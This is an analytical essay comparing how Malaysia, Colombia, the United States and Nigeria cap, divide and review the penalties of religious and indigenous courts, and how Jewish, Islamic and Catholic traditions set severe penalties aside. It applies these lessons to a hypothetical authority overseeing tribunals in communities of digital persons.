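Children should not take part in severe penance, even if they ask. In 2008 a jury in Manchester convicted a man of child cruelty for letting two boys, aged 13 and 15, beat themselves with bladed chains at an Ashura ceremony. Adults may lawfully do the same. A new digital mind may have an adult's vocabulary on its first day, so the enforcer would have to set a minimum period of independent life rather than a minimum age.

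Harrow's elders would probably find this unsatisfactory. Ansel could leave the fire a day after entering it, though the man he killed would still be dead. A penance he can stop expresses his repentance but doesn't give the tribunal power over him, and the elders wanted power over murderers who feel no remorse.

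## Limiting community courts without abolishing them

Most of the people Harrow's tribunal convicts will not want to do penance. The enforcer allows communities to fine and confine such offenders without their consent, but it still has to decide how much power a tribunal has and who corrects its mistakes. Malaysia, Colombia, the United States and Nigeria all have religious or indigenous courts that try criminal cases under their own law, while the state claims final authority. These states combine four tools in different ways: a cap on sentences, a division of crimes between community and state, an appeal, and a minimum core, meaning the few rights no community court may override.

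### Malaysia's cap on sentences

In Malaysia, each state makes Islamic law for its own Muslims, and its Syariah courts (the local spelling of sharia) apply it, but the federal parliament decides how severely those courts may punish. A single clause in the *Syariah Courts (Criminal Jurisdiction) Act 1965* (Laws of Malaysia, 2006) denies them jurisdiction over any offence punishable with more than three years in prison, a fine of more than RM5,000 (a little over a thousand US dollars) or more than six strokes of the cane.

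When an offence carries an excessive sentence, the clause removes the whole offence from the Syariah courts' jurisdiction instead of reducing the sentence. If a state prescribes amputation for theft, its Syariah judges cannot convict a thief under that provision and give him three years instead, though the provision can remain in the statute book.

The Islamic party PAS has governed Kelantan, a conservative state in north-east Malaysia, since 1990. The state assembly passed a code of hudud offences in 1993, with amputation for theft and stoning for adultery, and a revised version in 2015. *Analysis of the Kelantan Syariah Criminal Offences Enactment* (2021), by the women's rights group Sisters in Islam and two partner organisations, records that the code received royal assent in 2015 but has no legal effect, because its punishments exceed the federal maximum.

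Kelantan also has a second code that its courts do use. The 2019 version, in force since November 2021, has 68 sections, compared with 35 in the law it replaced. The new offences include disobeying one's parents and getting a tattoo without a religious reason. Drinking alcohol is punishable by a fine of up to RM5,000, up to three years in prison and up to six strokes, the federal maximum for each. The federal cap keeps penalties fairly low but does not limit how much conduct a state can criminalize.

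The federal cap also covers only the kinds of punishment Parliament named. The 2019 code lets judges add or substitute "alternative" punishments such as community service and rehabilitation. Sisters in Islam, which campaigns against the code, cautiously argues that these take the total beyond the cap. The danger is real, because a year of compulsory religious rehabilitation may be harder to bear than six months in prison, and the federal clause does not mention rehabilitation.

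Counting strokes is also a crude way to measure how severe a caning is. Malaysia's ordinary criminal courts can order up to 24 strokes with a heavy rattan cane on bare skin, which often leaves permanent scars. Syariah officers use a lighter cane and limited force, and the offender stays clothed, so six of their strokes hurt much less than six ordered by an ordinary court. But in 2018, officers in the state of Terengganu caned two women in front of about a hundred people for attempting to have sex with each other. Much of that punishment was humiliation, which the cap on strokes doesn't limit.

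PAS has tried for a decade to raise the limits. In 2016 its president, Abdul Hadi Awang, proposed new maximums of 30 years in prison, a fine of RM100,000 and 100 strokes (Free Malaysia Today's *RUU355 amendments may be tabled in Parliament this year, says minister*, 2024). A hundred lashes is the Quran's penalty for sex outside marriage, so the change would have legalised one of the hudud punishments, though not stoning or amputation. He introduced the bill amid an uproar in April 2017, but the house put off the debate (The Star's *Hadi tables Bill, but it could stay stuck*, 2017). In 2018 it again adjourned without debating the bill. The government's lawyers approved another version in October 2022, just before Parliament dissolved. Two years later the minister for religious affairs said it was not on the agenda for the upcoming session (The Star's *RUU 355 won’t be tabled in upcoming Parliament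 session, says Mohd Na'im*, 2024).

The argument for raising the cap is better than this record suggests. Free Malaysia Today's *Jerlun MP calls for re-tabling of Bill 355* (2025) quotes an opposition member who wants Syariah penalties on an equal footing with those of the civil courts. A state that hangs murderers seems to have little ground for forbidding a religious judge to order a seventh stroke of a light cane. The enforcer is less open to this complaint because it is also bound by its own ban on severe suffering. The Malaysian cap has probably survived because the people who want to exceed it need a majority in a parliament that also represents everyone else.

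### Dividing crimes between state and federation

A Kelantanese lawyer, Nik Elin Zurina Nik Abdul Rashid, and her daughter petitioned the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest court, to annul parts of the 2019 code. On 9 February 2024 the court ruled for them by eight votes to one. The press reported that the court struck down 16 provisions, but the law report of *Nik Elin Zurina Nik Abdul Rashid & Anor v. Kerajaan Negeri Kelantan* (2024) lists 17.

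Chief Justice Tengku Maimun Tuan Mat wrote that the case had "absolutely nothing to do with undermining the religion of Islam". The judges had to decide only whether Kelantan's assembly or the federal parliament was entitled to make these laws. She removed Kelantan's expert opinions on what the precepts of Islam include from the record, because the judges' job was to interpret the constitution, not to determine the content of Islamic doctrine.

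Malaysia's constitution lets the states punish Muslims for offences against the precepts of Islam, "except in regard to matters included in the Federal List". Because that list includes criminal law, a broad reading of the exception would leave the states no power to punish anything, so the judges needed a test. They first look at what a provision is really about, whatever its wording, and then ask whether the offence is purely religious, meaning that it concerns belief, the sanctity of Islam and its institutions, or Islamic morality. Even a purely religious offence is beyond a state's power if it falls under a subject on the federal list or belongs to general criminal law, which can apply to people of any religion for the sake of public order, safety, health or morality. This holds whether or not Parliament has passed such a law.

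Kelantan therefore lost its provisions on incest, sodomy, sexual harassment, gambling and false evidence in Syariah courts. It also lost its provision on damaging places of worship, which the chief justice classed as hate crime. It kept its bans on handing over Muslim children to non-Muslims and on spreading words contrary to Islamic law that are likely to cause a breach of the peace.

The judges needed little theology to do this, since anyone can consider whether a law could sensibly apply to outsiders. But the test does not separate religious offences from general ones very clearly. The chief justice quoted an earlier judgment that lists sex outside marriage as a religious offence, yet Parliament could forbid it to everyone as easily as it forbids incest.

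The ruling has a more serious drawback for the enforcer, because it takes away Kelantan's power over many offences that have victims and leaves it those that consist of wrong belief or neglected worship. The judgment's examples of valid state offences include teaching false doctrine and missing Friday prayers. A federation can accept this division because everyone then gets the same protection against violence. But the division nearly reverses the belief–practice distinction, so an enforcer that copied it would let Harrow's elders try people for heresy but not for theft.

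The ruling has also been easy to defy. Astro Awani's *16 Seksyen Enakmen Kanun Jenayah Syariah Kelantan akan diluluskan semula* (2026) reports that Kelantan's chief minister, Mohd Nassuruddin Daud, told a PAS meeting in July 2026 that his government would bring the laws back whenever somebody had them annulled. On 12 August the assembly unanimously passed a replacement, which Malaysiakini's *Kelantan govt passes new syariah criminal offences law* (2026) describes as a response to the ruling. Its provisions deal with changes of gender and the parts of the body that Muslims must keep covered, according to The Star's *Gender change, protection of modesty among provisions in new Kelantan Syariah Bill* (2026).

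Whether the new law respects the ruling is open to dispute. Nik Elin read all 147 pages and thinks at least 11 provisions are vulnerable to challenge, but does not intend to sue again (Alhadjri, *Lawyer whose challenge struck down 16 Kelantan syariah provisions flags 11 more*, 2026). The state's deputy chief minister said Kelantan was ready to defend the law in court (The Star, *We are ready to fight*, 2026). Until somebody sues, judges will presume that the law is valid.

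Who may sue is therefore very important. The sole dissenter in 2024 would have dismissed the petition because the two women could not show that the code had harmed them. He feared that busybodies would flood the court. The majority replied that an invalid law is reason enough for a challenge, and that the constitution does not require judges to wait for the right person to appear. The enforcer should side with the majority, because the right person to challenge Harrow's code might be a prisoner who cannot sue while Harrow has them paused.

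### Sixty lashes in Jambaló

Colombia's 1991 constitution lets indigenous authorities judge their own members by their own rules, provided those rules do not violate the constitution or the law. Taken literally, that condition could cancel the permission, since almost any unfamiliar punishment conflicts with some law. The Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) has read the condition more narrowly, most famously in *Sentencia No. T-523/97* (1997).

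In August 1996 guerrillas murdered Marden Betancur, the mayor of Jambaló, a Páez town in south-west Colombia. The Páez community councils, called cabildos, arrested Francisco Gembuel and five others but did not try to punish the gunmen. They accused the six of making the mayor a target by publicly claiming that he was setting up a security force and misusing public money, and by denouncing him to the guerrillas as a paramilitary. Gembuel was a prominent Páez politician, and he said that the investigators were his political enemies.

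Gembuel asked for a lawyer. The councils allowed him a defender, but only a permanent member of the community who knew its customs. He then asked an ordinary judge to stop the proceedings. Before the judge ruled, a general assembly found him guilty and sentenced him to 60 lashes, expulsion from the territory, and loss of the right to vote or hold office. When officials began to carry out the whipping, his relatives and some townspeople caused such disorder that the governor postponed it. Two lower courts ruled for Gembuel, and the first called the whipping torture.

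The Constitutional Court reversed them in October 1997. It began with its 1996 rule that judges should maximise the autonomy of indigenous communities. The state may restrict that autonomy only to protect an interest of higher rank, and only by the least restrictive means. This resembles strict scrutiny, applied to a whole community instead of an individual believer.

The limits that pass this test everywhere are the right to life and the bans on slavery and torture, because the judges think people of every culture would find it intolerable to breach them. The Colombian constitution adds legality, which requires the procedure, the offence and the penalty to follow the community's own rules, so that the accused could have foreseen them. In the 1996 case, for example, the Court refused to let an Embera-Chamí community send a murderer to an ordinary prison for 20 years, because its own tradition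 had no such penalty.

Gembuel's trial met the condition. Páez procedure has no lawyers, but he could speak for himself before the assembly. It allows no appeal, because the Páez regard the assembly as infallible. The judges accepted both features. They also thought that Gembuel, a former president of the region's main indigenous organisation, had denied belonging to the community only when it became convenient.

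The remaining question was the whip, which is normally used for driving cattle. The Páez adopted it from the Spanish, but for them it represents lightning, which mediates between light and darkness and so purifies the offender. The judges concluded that its purpose was symbolic and not to cause excessive suffering. They also found that the lashes would do minimal bodily harm, because they would fall on the calves of a man who was standing and fully clothed. They therefore decided that the penalty was not severe enough to be torture. They did not consider it degrading either, since the Páez use it routinely to help the offender regain his place in the community.

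The judges distinguished their case from *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that three strokes of a birch had degraded a schoolboy on the Isle of Man. They noted that Tyrer was 15 and had to lower his trousers and bend over a table, while Gembuel was an adult and would keep his clothes on. They also wrote that the Isle of Man was a modern and highly developed society, whereas the Páez kept the traditions of their ancestors.

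Parts of this reasoning are unconvincing. The assembly could hardly have been restoring Gembuel to his place in the community while expelling him from it. The judges found it significant that none of the condemned men had objected to the whip, but Gembuel had filed his petition before the assembly chose a penalty, and his relatives had physically stopped the whipping. The judges' contrast between developed and traditional societies also suggests that a Páez man is harder to degrade than an English-speaking boy.

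A fairer reading separates pain from humiliation. Humiliation depends on what a community takes an act to mean, and a judge in the Colombian capital may misread a Páez rite. Pain depends much less on meaning. The finding that the lashes would do little injury would be enough to support the ruling on torture, and the enforcer should rely only on findings of that kind. If the belief that whipping purifies could excuse the pain it causes, Harrow's elders could use the same argument to excuse burning.

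The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Colombia, has since taken a stricter view of flogging than the Colombian Court. In *Caesar v. Trinidad and Tobago* (2005), it found that 15 strokes of a cat-o'-nine-tails were torture, and it condemned judicial corporal punishment in general. The flogging in *Caesar* was far more brutal than the one in Jambaló, and it was an ordinary state penalty with no basis in indigenous tradition. But a rule against all corporal punishment would make the Colombian Court's inquiry into how much a particular whipping hurts irrelevant.

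There is a case for keeping that inquiry. The Colombian judges warned that telling indigenous people to replace their penalties with Western ones would protect only the customs the majority already shares. Many offenders would rather take 60 light lashes on the calf than spend a year in prison, and a state that allows imprisonment but forbids whipping is partly following its own habits.

Colombia also extends community autonomy to religion. In judgment SU-510 of 1998, the Constitutional Court let Arhuaco authorities restrict Pentecostal preaching and public worship on their land because the traditional religion held the community together, but it did not let them punish a member merely for his new faith. The Court thus protected belief but gave the community wide power over religious practice, including the teaching that an enforcer should protect. Pentecostals could still worship outside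 the territory, but a digital convert would have that option only if he could run somewhere else.

### Tribal courts in the United States

American tribes kept their own criminal law when the United States surrounded them, and Congress has cut it back in stages. In 1881 a Lakota man named Crow Dog killed a chief, Spotted Tail. The families settled the killing in the traditional way, with a payment of $600, eight horses and a blanket. Federal prosecutors then won a death sentence against Crow Dog, but the Supreme Court freed him in 1883 because Congress had not given federal courts power over such a killing. The settlement outraged many Americans, and in 1885 Congress responded with the Major Crimes Act, which lets federal courts try murder and other serious crimes between Indians on reservations.

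The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 limits tribal courts in the cases they still try. The Bill of Rights does not bind tribes, so Congress imposed most of it by statute, including the bans on cruel and unusual punishment and on trying somebody twice for the same offence. Congress left out the rule against an established religion because some tribal governments are theocratic. The Act also capped sentences at six months in prison and a $500 fine for each offence, raised in 1986 to one year and $5,000.

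In 2010 the Tribal Law and Order Act turned the cap into a bargain. A tribe may now impose up to three years and $15,000 for an offence, and up to nine years in one proceeding, if the defendant has a previous conviction for a comparable offence or if state or federal law would allow more than a year for it. In return, the tribe must:

- give defendants effective lawyers, and pay for them if the defendant is poor;
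- use judges with legal training and a licence to practise;
- publish its criminal laws and rules of procedure;
- record the trial.

Most tribes have not taken up the offer, mainly because lawyers and qualified judges are expensive. Some may also dislike the requirement itself, because a tribe that hires licensed lawyers to argue before licensed judges has a court much like everybody else's. The Colombian judges wanted to avoid that outcome when they let the Páez refuse a lawyer.

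The nine-year total was necessary because prosecutors were stacking offences. The Pascua Yaqui tribe in Arizona sentenced Beatrice Miranda to 910 days for eight violations in a single incident, when the maximum for each offence was one year. In *Miranda v. Anchondo* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the sentence because the law then limited only the term for each offence. Any per-offence cap allows this, and a legislature can lengthen sentences by dividing one act into more crimes.

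A cap on tribal sentences can also fail in the opposite way, when a tribe may not punish a serious crime adequately and the federal government does not punish it at all. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2010 that federal prosecutors had declined about half of the Indian country criminal matters they resolved over five years, and about two thirds of those involving sexual abuse. Weak evidence was a common reason, so the figures do not prove neglect. But when prosecutors declined a case, the victim was left with a tribal court that could sentence the attacker to no more than a year. The 2010 Act required the Justice Department to publish its refusals to prosecute, which at least lets outsiders see the gap in enforcement.

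Federal judges can do little when a tribe breaks the 1968 Act. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, sued because its rules gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Act lets individuals go to federal court only to challenge their detention, which left her complaint about unequal treatment to the tribe. When leaders of a Seneca community in New York banished several members for alleged treason, a federal appeals court held in *Poodry v. Tonawanda Band* (1996) that banishment restricted their liberty enough to count as detention. Colombian law would have allowed the same penalty.

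### Sentences and punishments in Nigeria

Nigeria has no cap on the punishments such courts can impose. In 1999 the governor of Zamfara, a northern state, announced that the state would adopt Islamic criminal law. The code took effect in January 2000, and eleven other northern states soon followed. Their codes provide for flogging, amputation and stoning, though the national constitution forbids the states to adopt a religion. In 2002 the federal attorney general wrote to the governors that no court may punish Muslims more severely than others for the same offence. The federal government never took the matter to the Supreme Court.

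The harshest sentences have nevertheless mostly gone unenforced. Human Rights Watch counted at least ten sentences of stoning by 2004, none of them carried out. Courts ordered dozens of amputations, but officials performed very few, all early on. Buba Bello Jangebe lost his right hand in March 2000 for stealing a cow. Other convicts waited in prison for years for amputations that officials were unwilling to carry out.

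Appeals account for part of the gap. In 2002 a Sharia court in Katsina sentenced Amina Lawal to be stoned for adultery after she had a child while divorced. The state's Sharia Court of Appeal acquitted her in September 2003 by four votes to one, relying entirely on Islamic law. The court held that she had been entitled to withdraw her confession, and that the trial court had sat with one judge where the code required three. Her lawyers also cited a classical doctrine that a pregnancy can lie dormant for years, which meant her former husband might have been the father. An international campaign surely helped her, but the judges could acquit her without declaring the code wrong, and devout Muslims could accept the result.

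Appeals have done little to prevent flogging, because it is quick. In January 2001 Zamfara gave Bariya Magazu, a teenage mother, 100 lashes for sex outside marriage although she was trying to appeal. She had said that three men forced her to have sex. Statistics about sentences that were never carried out therefore make the system look better than it was. The condemned were safest when the penalty was so extreme that it drew international attention and no official wanted to sign the order.

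Recent disputes have concerned blasphemy. In August 2020 a Sharia court in Kano sentenced Yahaya Sharif-Aminu, a young singer, to death by hanging for a song he shared on WhatsApp. He had no lawyer at his trial. A higher court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial, and in 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld that order but ruled that the blasphemy law was constitutional. In April 2025 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, found Kano's blasphemy provisions incompatible with Nigeria's human rights obligations. That September, with Sharif-Aminu still in prison, Nigeria's Supreme Court allowed him to file a late appeal.

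He has been in custody throughout for something he sang. An appeal kept him alive, but he still lost those years, and most of the judges who heard his case agreed with the law that put him there. Abolishing the Sharia courts would not have protected him entirely, because a community can also punish dissent through ordinary courts. In 2022 an ordinary court in Kano sentenced Mubarak Bala, an atheist, to 24 years in prison for Facebook posts about Islam. An appeal court later reduced the sentence to five years.

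### How the tools fail

| Tool | What it leaves the community | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on sentences (Malaysia, United States) | Its own offences, judges and procedure, with modest penalties | Courts stack offences or invent penalties that the cap omits; serious crimes go unpunished | Long total sentences, and cases that the state declines |
| Minimum core (Colombia, United States) | Everything outside a short list, including unfamiliar punishments | Judges let a rite's meaning excuse its pain, or may hear no complaint | In a judgment, if a victim manages to petition |
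| Division of crimes (Malaysia, United States) | Whichever offences the state assigns to it | The community re-enacts what it lost; the state neglects its own share | New statutes, new lawsuits and unprosecuted crimes |
| Appeal (Nigeria) | Its whole code, applied by its own judges | Quick punishments finish first; the condemned wait for years | A gap between sentences passed and sentences carried out |

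The cap is the easiest limit to check, because anyone can compare a sentence with a number, and Kelantan's unused hudud code is good evidence that it works against the worst penalties. A minimum core protects people from abuses that a cap doesn't cover, such as enslavement or trial under secret rules, but somebody has to interpret it. Dividing crimes by subject is mainly useful for deciding who tries a murder. It would be a poor safeguard by itself, since a community may treat people worst in the matters left entirely to it.

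Unlike the others, appeal depends on time. Lawal survived because the court had postponed her stoning until she had weaned her daughter, and her lawyers used the delay to appeal. A computed punishment has no such delay unless somebody builds one in.

### Courts that judge digital persons

A Malaysian cap applied to Harrow without changes would hardly limit it, because, like Harrow's own confinement clause, it does not specify whose clock measures the term. Even if the prisoner's clock counted, Harrow could speed him up a thousandfold and finish the three years in about 26 hours, and the neighbours might not notice that he had gone. Strokes are an even worse unit, because an engineer can set a simulated cane to hurt as much as he likes. The enforcer already has a schedule that measures suffering, so the cap on a community's penalties can use the same measurements with lower limits. For the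 ordinary penalties in Harrow's code, it might read:

> 1. A community court may not confine a person for more than three years, whether measured by his own experience or by the time that passes outside.
> 2. This limit covers everything the court imposes for one course of conduct, however many offences the code makes of it and whatever the code calls the penalty.
> 3. Nobody may copy a person in custody or run him faster than the people outside.
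> 4. If the code prescribes a penalty that the ban forbids, the court may not try that offence until the code provides a lawful penalty.

Three years is a plausible starting point only because Malaysia and the United States both arrived at it, by different routes. The second rule covers stacked offences and compulsory "rehabilitation". The third stops Harrow from multiplying a sentence by copying the prisoner, and ensures that time passes at the same rate for the prisoner as for his family and lawyer.

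The fourth rule follows Malaysia in removing the whole offence. Harrow's elders can keep their provision about the fire in one book, as Kelantan keeps its hudud code, and write a second book that their tribunal can use. Trimming each unlawful sentence to the maximum would be gentler on the elders, but they would have no reason to write the second book, and members would never know what penalty to expect. A community might accept this arrangement for doctrinal as well as legal reasons, as some Muslim governments have accepted the suspension of hudud.

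Ansel's murder is a problem for this cap, because three years is very little for a killing, and a family that gets no justice may take revenge. The enforcer could try such cases itself, as American federal courts do, or let Harrow earn a higher limit. The bargain of 2010 would work well here with one change. Its conditions should protect the accused without dictating how the court is organized, so Harrow would have to publish its code, record its trials and give the accused a defender who is independent of the elders, but it would not have to hire lawyers. If the enforcer does reserve murder for itself, it should publish every case it declines to try, with its reasons, so that Harrow can point to crimes the enforcer has ignored.

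The Colombian minimum core carries over almost whole, but each item needs translating:

- The right to life has to forbid deleting a person, and also pausing him with no date for his return.
- The ban on slavery matters more than it does in Jambaló, where forced work for the community is a usual penalty, because a digital convict could work without sleep for a sentence of any length.
- The ban on torture is already the ban on severe suffering.
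- Legality requires a code that people can read before they act, and forbids a penalty that the elders invent afterwards.

Two of the limits have no equivalent in Colombia because no human court needed them. A tribunal may not punish a prisoner by altering his memories, beliefs or wishes, even if the change would make him a better person by the tribunal's own standards. Expulsion, which the Colombian judges approved without much difficulty, is lawful only if the exiled person has another machine to run on.

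Complaints also have to be possible without the prisoner's help. Martinez had rights under the 1968 Act, but no court would hear her. A digital prisoner might be unable to contact a court even if one would hear the case. Every sentence of confinement should therefore be sent automatically to someone outside Harrow, and people other than the prisoner should be able to challenge the code itself, as Nik Elin did.

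Appeals need the most adaptation, and they should suspend the punishment. If Harrow broke the cap and sped the prisoner up, he could serve decades before the judges reached a decision, and a successful appeal would do him almost no good. Until the appeal ends, the enforcer could move him to a neutral machine, where he would run at ordinary speed and could talk freely to his defender. If he is dangerous, he can stay confined there, and the time should count towards his sentence.

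Harrow's own higher tribunal, if it has one, should hear the appeal first. Lawal's judges knew the arguments in Islamic law that could free her, and their verdict carried an authority in Katsina that a foreign court's would have lacked. An enforcer ruling on the elders' scripture would lack that kind of knowledge and standing. The enforcer should conduct its own review afterwards, covering only the cap and the minimum core. It has to keep that last review, however learned the elders are, because Harrow's tribunal may well consider itself infallible, as the Páez assembly does.

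## Keeping a doctrine of punishment without carrying it out

Harrow's elders may ask what is left of a penal law that nobody may carry out. Older religious traditions offer better examples than Kelantan, whose hudud code goes unused only because it lacks federal permission. Jewish, Muslim and Christian scholars kept teaching the severe penalties in their scriptures, and many found reasons in their own law to apply them rarely or never.

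### The rabbis and the death penalty

The Torah prescribes death for murder, adultery, breaking the Sabbath and many other offences. The rabbis who compiled the Mishnah, the oldest code of rabbinic law, around the year 200 kept these penalties but demanded evidence that almost no prosecution could have produced. Two witnesses had to see the crime. Somebody also had to warn the offender just beforehand that he would die for it, and he had to reply that he knew this and would go ahead anyway. According to the Talmud, the later commentary on the Mishnah (translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts), judges asked each witness whether the killer had accepted the warning and had then struck within the time it takes to speak a short phrase. If the witnesses contradicted each other even about an irrelevant detail, the court could not execute the accused.

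The best-known discussion of how often a court should execute people is Mishnah Makkot 1:10, which appears with the Talmud's comments in Sefaria's *Makkot 7a*. A court that executes one person in seven years is "destructive", and Rabbi Elazar ben Azarya applies the word to a court that executes one person in seventy years. Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva say that if they had been judges, no one would ever have been executed. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel replies that the two of them would have increased the number of murderers in Israel.

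Later rabbis worked out how Tarfon and Akiva could have avoided executing anyone. They would have asked the witnesses to a murder whether the victim was healthy, because killing someone who already had a fatal condition did not carry the death penalty. Rav Ashi adds that a post-mortem could not settle the question, since the sword might have gone in where the fatal defect was and hidden it. Nobody in the passage answers Shimon ben Gamliel's objection. He had a point, because a judge who can always find such a doubt will acquit however strong the evidence is.

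The rabbis did something similar with the law in Deuteronomy that tells a town to stone a stubborn and rebellious son. The parents must say that he will not obey "our voice", and in Posen Library's *Bavli Sanhedrin* Rabbi Judah concludes that they must have identical voices, and therefore the same appearance and height. According to an anonymous teaching on the same page, no such son ever existed or ever will, and God included the law so that people could be rewarded for studying it. Rabbi Yonatan disagrees, saying he once sat on such a son's grave. Rabbi Sacks, a former chief rabbi in Britain, took the teaching to mean that the law showed how serious the case was without specifying what anyone should do about it.

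These texts are weaker evidence of mercy than they look. According to Posen Library's *Mishnah Sanhedrin*, Jewish authorities had already lost the power to execute under Roman rule, so Tarfon and Akiva were renouncing a power they did not have. The Mishnah also tells judges to put a murderer whom the rules of evidence protect in a cell on meagre bread and water, a diet that would kill him, according to the Talmud.

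After the courts lost the power to execute, the rabbis taught that providence would punish offenders instead. In Sefaria's text of Sanhedrin 37b, they teach that the four kinds of execution still apply although the courts have stopped carrying them out. A man who deserved stoning falls from a roof, and one who deserved burning falls into a fire or dies of a snakebite. One who deserved the sword meets robbers, and one who deserved strangling drowns. The medieval commentator Ramban applied the same idea to the verse in Exodus that says the owner of an ox known to be dangerous shall die if it kills someone. In Sefaria's *death at the hands of the heavens*, he passes on the tradition that the owner will die by the hand of Heaven.

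### Doubt and famine in Islamic law

Muslim jurists faced a more practical problem, since they worked under rulers who could carry out executions. Their main device was the maxim that judges should avoid the hudud in cases of doubt. Rabb's *Doubt in Islamic Law* illustrates it with a probably apocryphal story about Ali, the fourth caliph. A patrol found a man standing over a corpse with a bloody knife, and he confessed. Ali sentenced him to death, but the real killer came forward before the execution. The first man was a butcher who had just slaughtered a cow, and he had confessed because he thought nobody would believe he was innocent. Ali apparently let both men go.

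These jurists had a broader idea of doubt than an American jury does. It covered uncertain facts, unclear law and even moral unease about punishing. Someone who believes that God commanded a penalty cannot invoke doubt lightly. In NYU Law's *Embracing the Value of Doubt*, Rabb describes the believer's choice between punishing on uncertain grounds and perhaps disobeying the lawgiver by withholding the penalty. Most jurists decided that the lawgiver preferred restraint. Later jurists attributed the maxim to Muhammad, but early ones quoted it as an anonymous saying, Rabb (2010) found in *Islamic Legal Maxims as Substantive Canons of Construction*.

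Muslim jurists kept amputation as a punishment for theft but restricted it heavily. Mitiche (2025), in *A Decolonial Critique of the Maqāṣid-Based Approach to Sharīʿa*, explains that a judge may order it only if the thief secretly took goods worth more than a minimum amount from a secure place. Stealing food that spoils, or stealing from a close relative or the public treasury, is not punished by amputation. The judge should tell a defendant who has confessed that he may withdraw the confession at any time before the punishment. In 1982 and 1983 Saudi courts tried 4,925 people for theft and found that two cases met the conditions.

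Some figures in Mitiche's article conflict with its conclusion that the hudud have always been rare. Saudi Arabia executed four people for hudud offences between 1981 and 1992, but 50 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. The old rules also don't limit punishments that the state orders at its own discretion, which accounted for 180 of the country's 345 executions in 2024. Judges there have imposed discretionary sentences of thousands of lashes, although hudud sentences never exceed a hundred. If an enforcer got Harrow to stop using its fire, the elders might use some milder-sounding penalty more often, so the enforcer's limits have to cover every kind of punishment.

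Jurists who want to go beyond individual cases usually cite Umar, the second caliph. He is said to have suspended amputation for theft during a famine, although the Quran commands it, because hungry people were stealing to survive. Reformers infer that a ruler may set aside the letter of the law when it would defeat justice. More conservative scholars hold that Umar applied the law correctly, because famine raised a doubt about every theft. The second reading is more cautious, but it still lets believers stop a punishment without admitting that it was ever wrong.

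### A call for a moratorium

In 2003 Nicolas Sarkozy, then a French minister, challenged the Swiss scholar Tariq Ramadan on television to condemn stoning. Ramadan would only support a moratorium, which shocked many viewers. Two years later he published an appeal, reproduced in IslamiCity's *Moratorium on Death Penalty*, for an immediate halt to corporal punishment, stoning and executions in all Muslim-majority countries while scholars debated which texts were authentic and what conditions they set.

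Ramadan accepted that the penalties were in scripture, but he complained that scholars everywhere called them "almost never applicable" and then kept quiet while governments applied them, nearly always to women and the poor. Defendants often had no lawyer. He thought a just society might one day meet the conditions for applying the penalties, but no existing society did, and punishing people in the meantime betrayed the purposes of the law. He cited Umar as his precedent.

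Most of the scholars who replied rejected the call. Mitiche quotes Muzammil Siddiqi, who feared it would encourage others to disrespect God's laws, and the Egyptian jurist Tariq al-Bishri, who called it "juristically baseless". Carle (2011) reports that others accused Ramadan of pandering to the West by turning an internal debate into a media sensation.

Ali Gomaa, then the Mufti of Egypt, replied to Ramadan's appeal, and Zeri Islam published the reply with Ramadan's answer. Gomaa said that Egypt had not applied the hudud for more than a thousand years because the conditions for them were missing. He quoted a medieval author who said that a judge could once find forty qualified witnesses in a village but in his own day only one or two, and Gomaa doubted that there were any left. He argued that human reason cannot abolish a divine rule, but that a rule does not apply when its conditions are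 absent, just as a man who has lost his hand need not wash it before prayer. Still, he thought Ramadan's appeal would do more harm than good.

The two men agreed on nearly everything except whether to announce it. The Islamic law scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl said the same of the whole controversy and was puzzled by how bitter it became. Mitiche explains the bitterness by arguing that the penalties teach people how grave a sin is, and can do so only while some threat of enforcement remains. On this account, a formal suspension removes the threat and also looks like submission to foreign opinion. Ramadan's strong answer was that quiet disuse protects nobody where a government decides to revive the penalty. He pointed out that a woman had been stoned to death in Afghanistan that April.

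The enforcer has to agree with Ramadan about protection, since a prisoner cannot rely on the elders' restraint, but it can learn from his critics how to word its demands. It should forbid the burning without asking the elders to sign a moratorium, call their law obsolete or publicly agree. They can then tell their congregation, as Gomaa told Egypt, that the conditions for the penalty are absent.

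A government can suspend a penalty while still defending the law that imposes it, as Brunei did in 2019. On 3 April, it brought into force the last parts of its Syariah Penal Code, including death by stoning for adultery and gay sex. DW's *Brunei suspends death penalty for gay sex after backlash* (2019) reports that after a month of protests and calls for a boycott, Sultan Hassanal Bolkiah announced that Brunei's moratorium on executions would also cover the new code. Religion Clause's *Brunei Places Moratorium On Death Penalty Under Sharia Code* (2019) adds that he promised to ratify the United Nations convention against torture. But he blamed the outcry on "misperceptions" and predicted, according to CGTN's *Brunei extends death moratorium to sharia laws amid int'l outcry*, that the code's "merit will be evident".

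The Sultan gave no religious argument for the moratorium, and it does not cover the code's amputations and floggings. In one round of United Nations reviews, other states made 28 recommendations about Brunei's death penalty, and UPR Project at BCU's *Brunei Darussalam* notes that Brunei accepted none. Still, the country has executed nobody since 1957, and Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Brunei Darussalam*, an entry in an Italian campaign group's database, records no executions in 2026. The moratorium has held for seven years, though the Sultan could end it whenever he chose. Harrow could have a similar moratorium, but one that its elders could not end.

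### Vengeance left to God

Paul's letter to the Romans tells Christians not to avenge themselves, because God has said "Vengeance is mine; I will repay" (12:19). The verse suits the enforcer, since it affirms that wrongdoers will be punished but forbids victims to do the punishing. A few lines later (13:4), however, Paul calls the ruler God's servant, who carries the sword to punish evildoers. Christian governments used the second passage to justify executions for centuries, and the popes did so in their own territories until 1870. Harrow's elders govern a community, so they could claim that Paul was describing them.

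The Catholic Church has since narrowed what rulers may do. Its Catechism, the official summary of its teaching, had allowed execution only where nothing else could protect people's lives. Pope Francis replaced that passage in 2018. In the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018), execution is always "inadmissible", because it violates the dignity of the person. The Congregation, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, gave its reasons in a letter to the bishops:

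- A person keeps his dignity even after the worst crimes.
- Modern prisons can protect the public without killing anyone.
- Courts make mistakes.
- A living prisoner still has time to repent.

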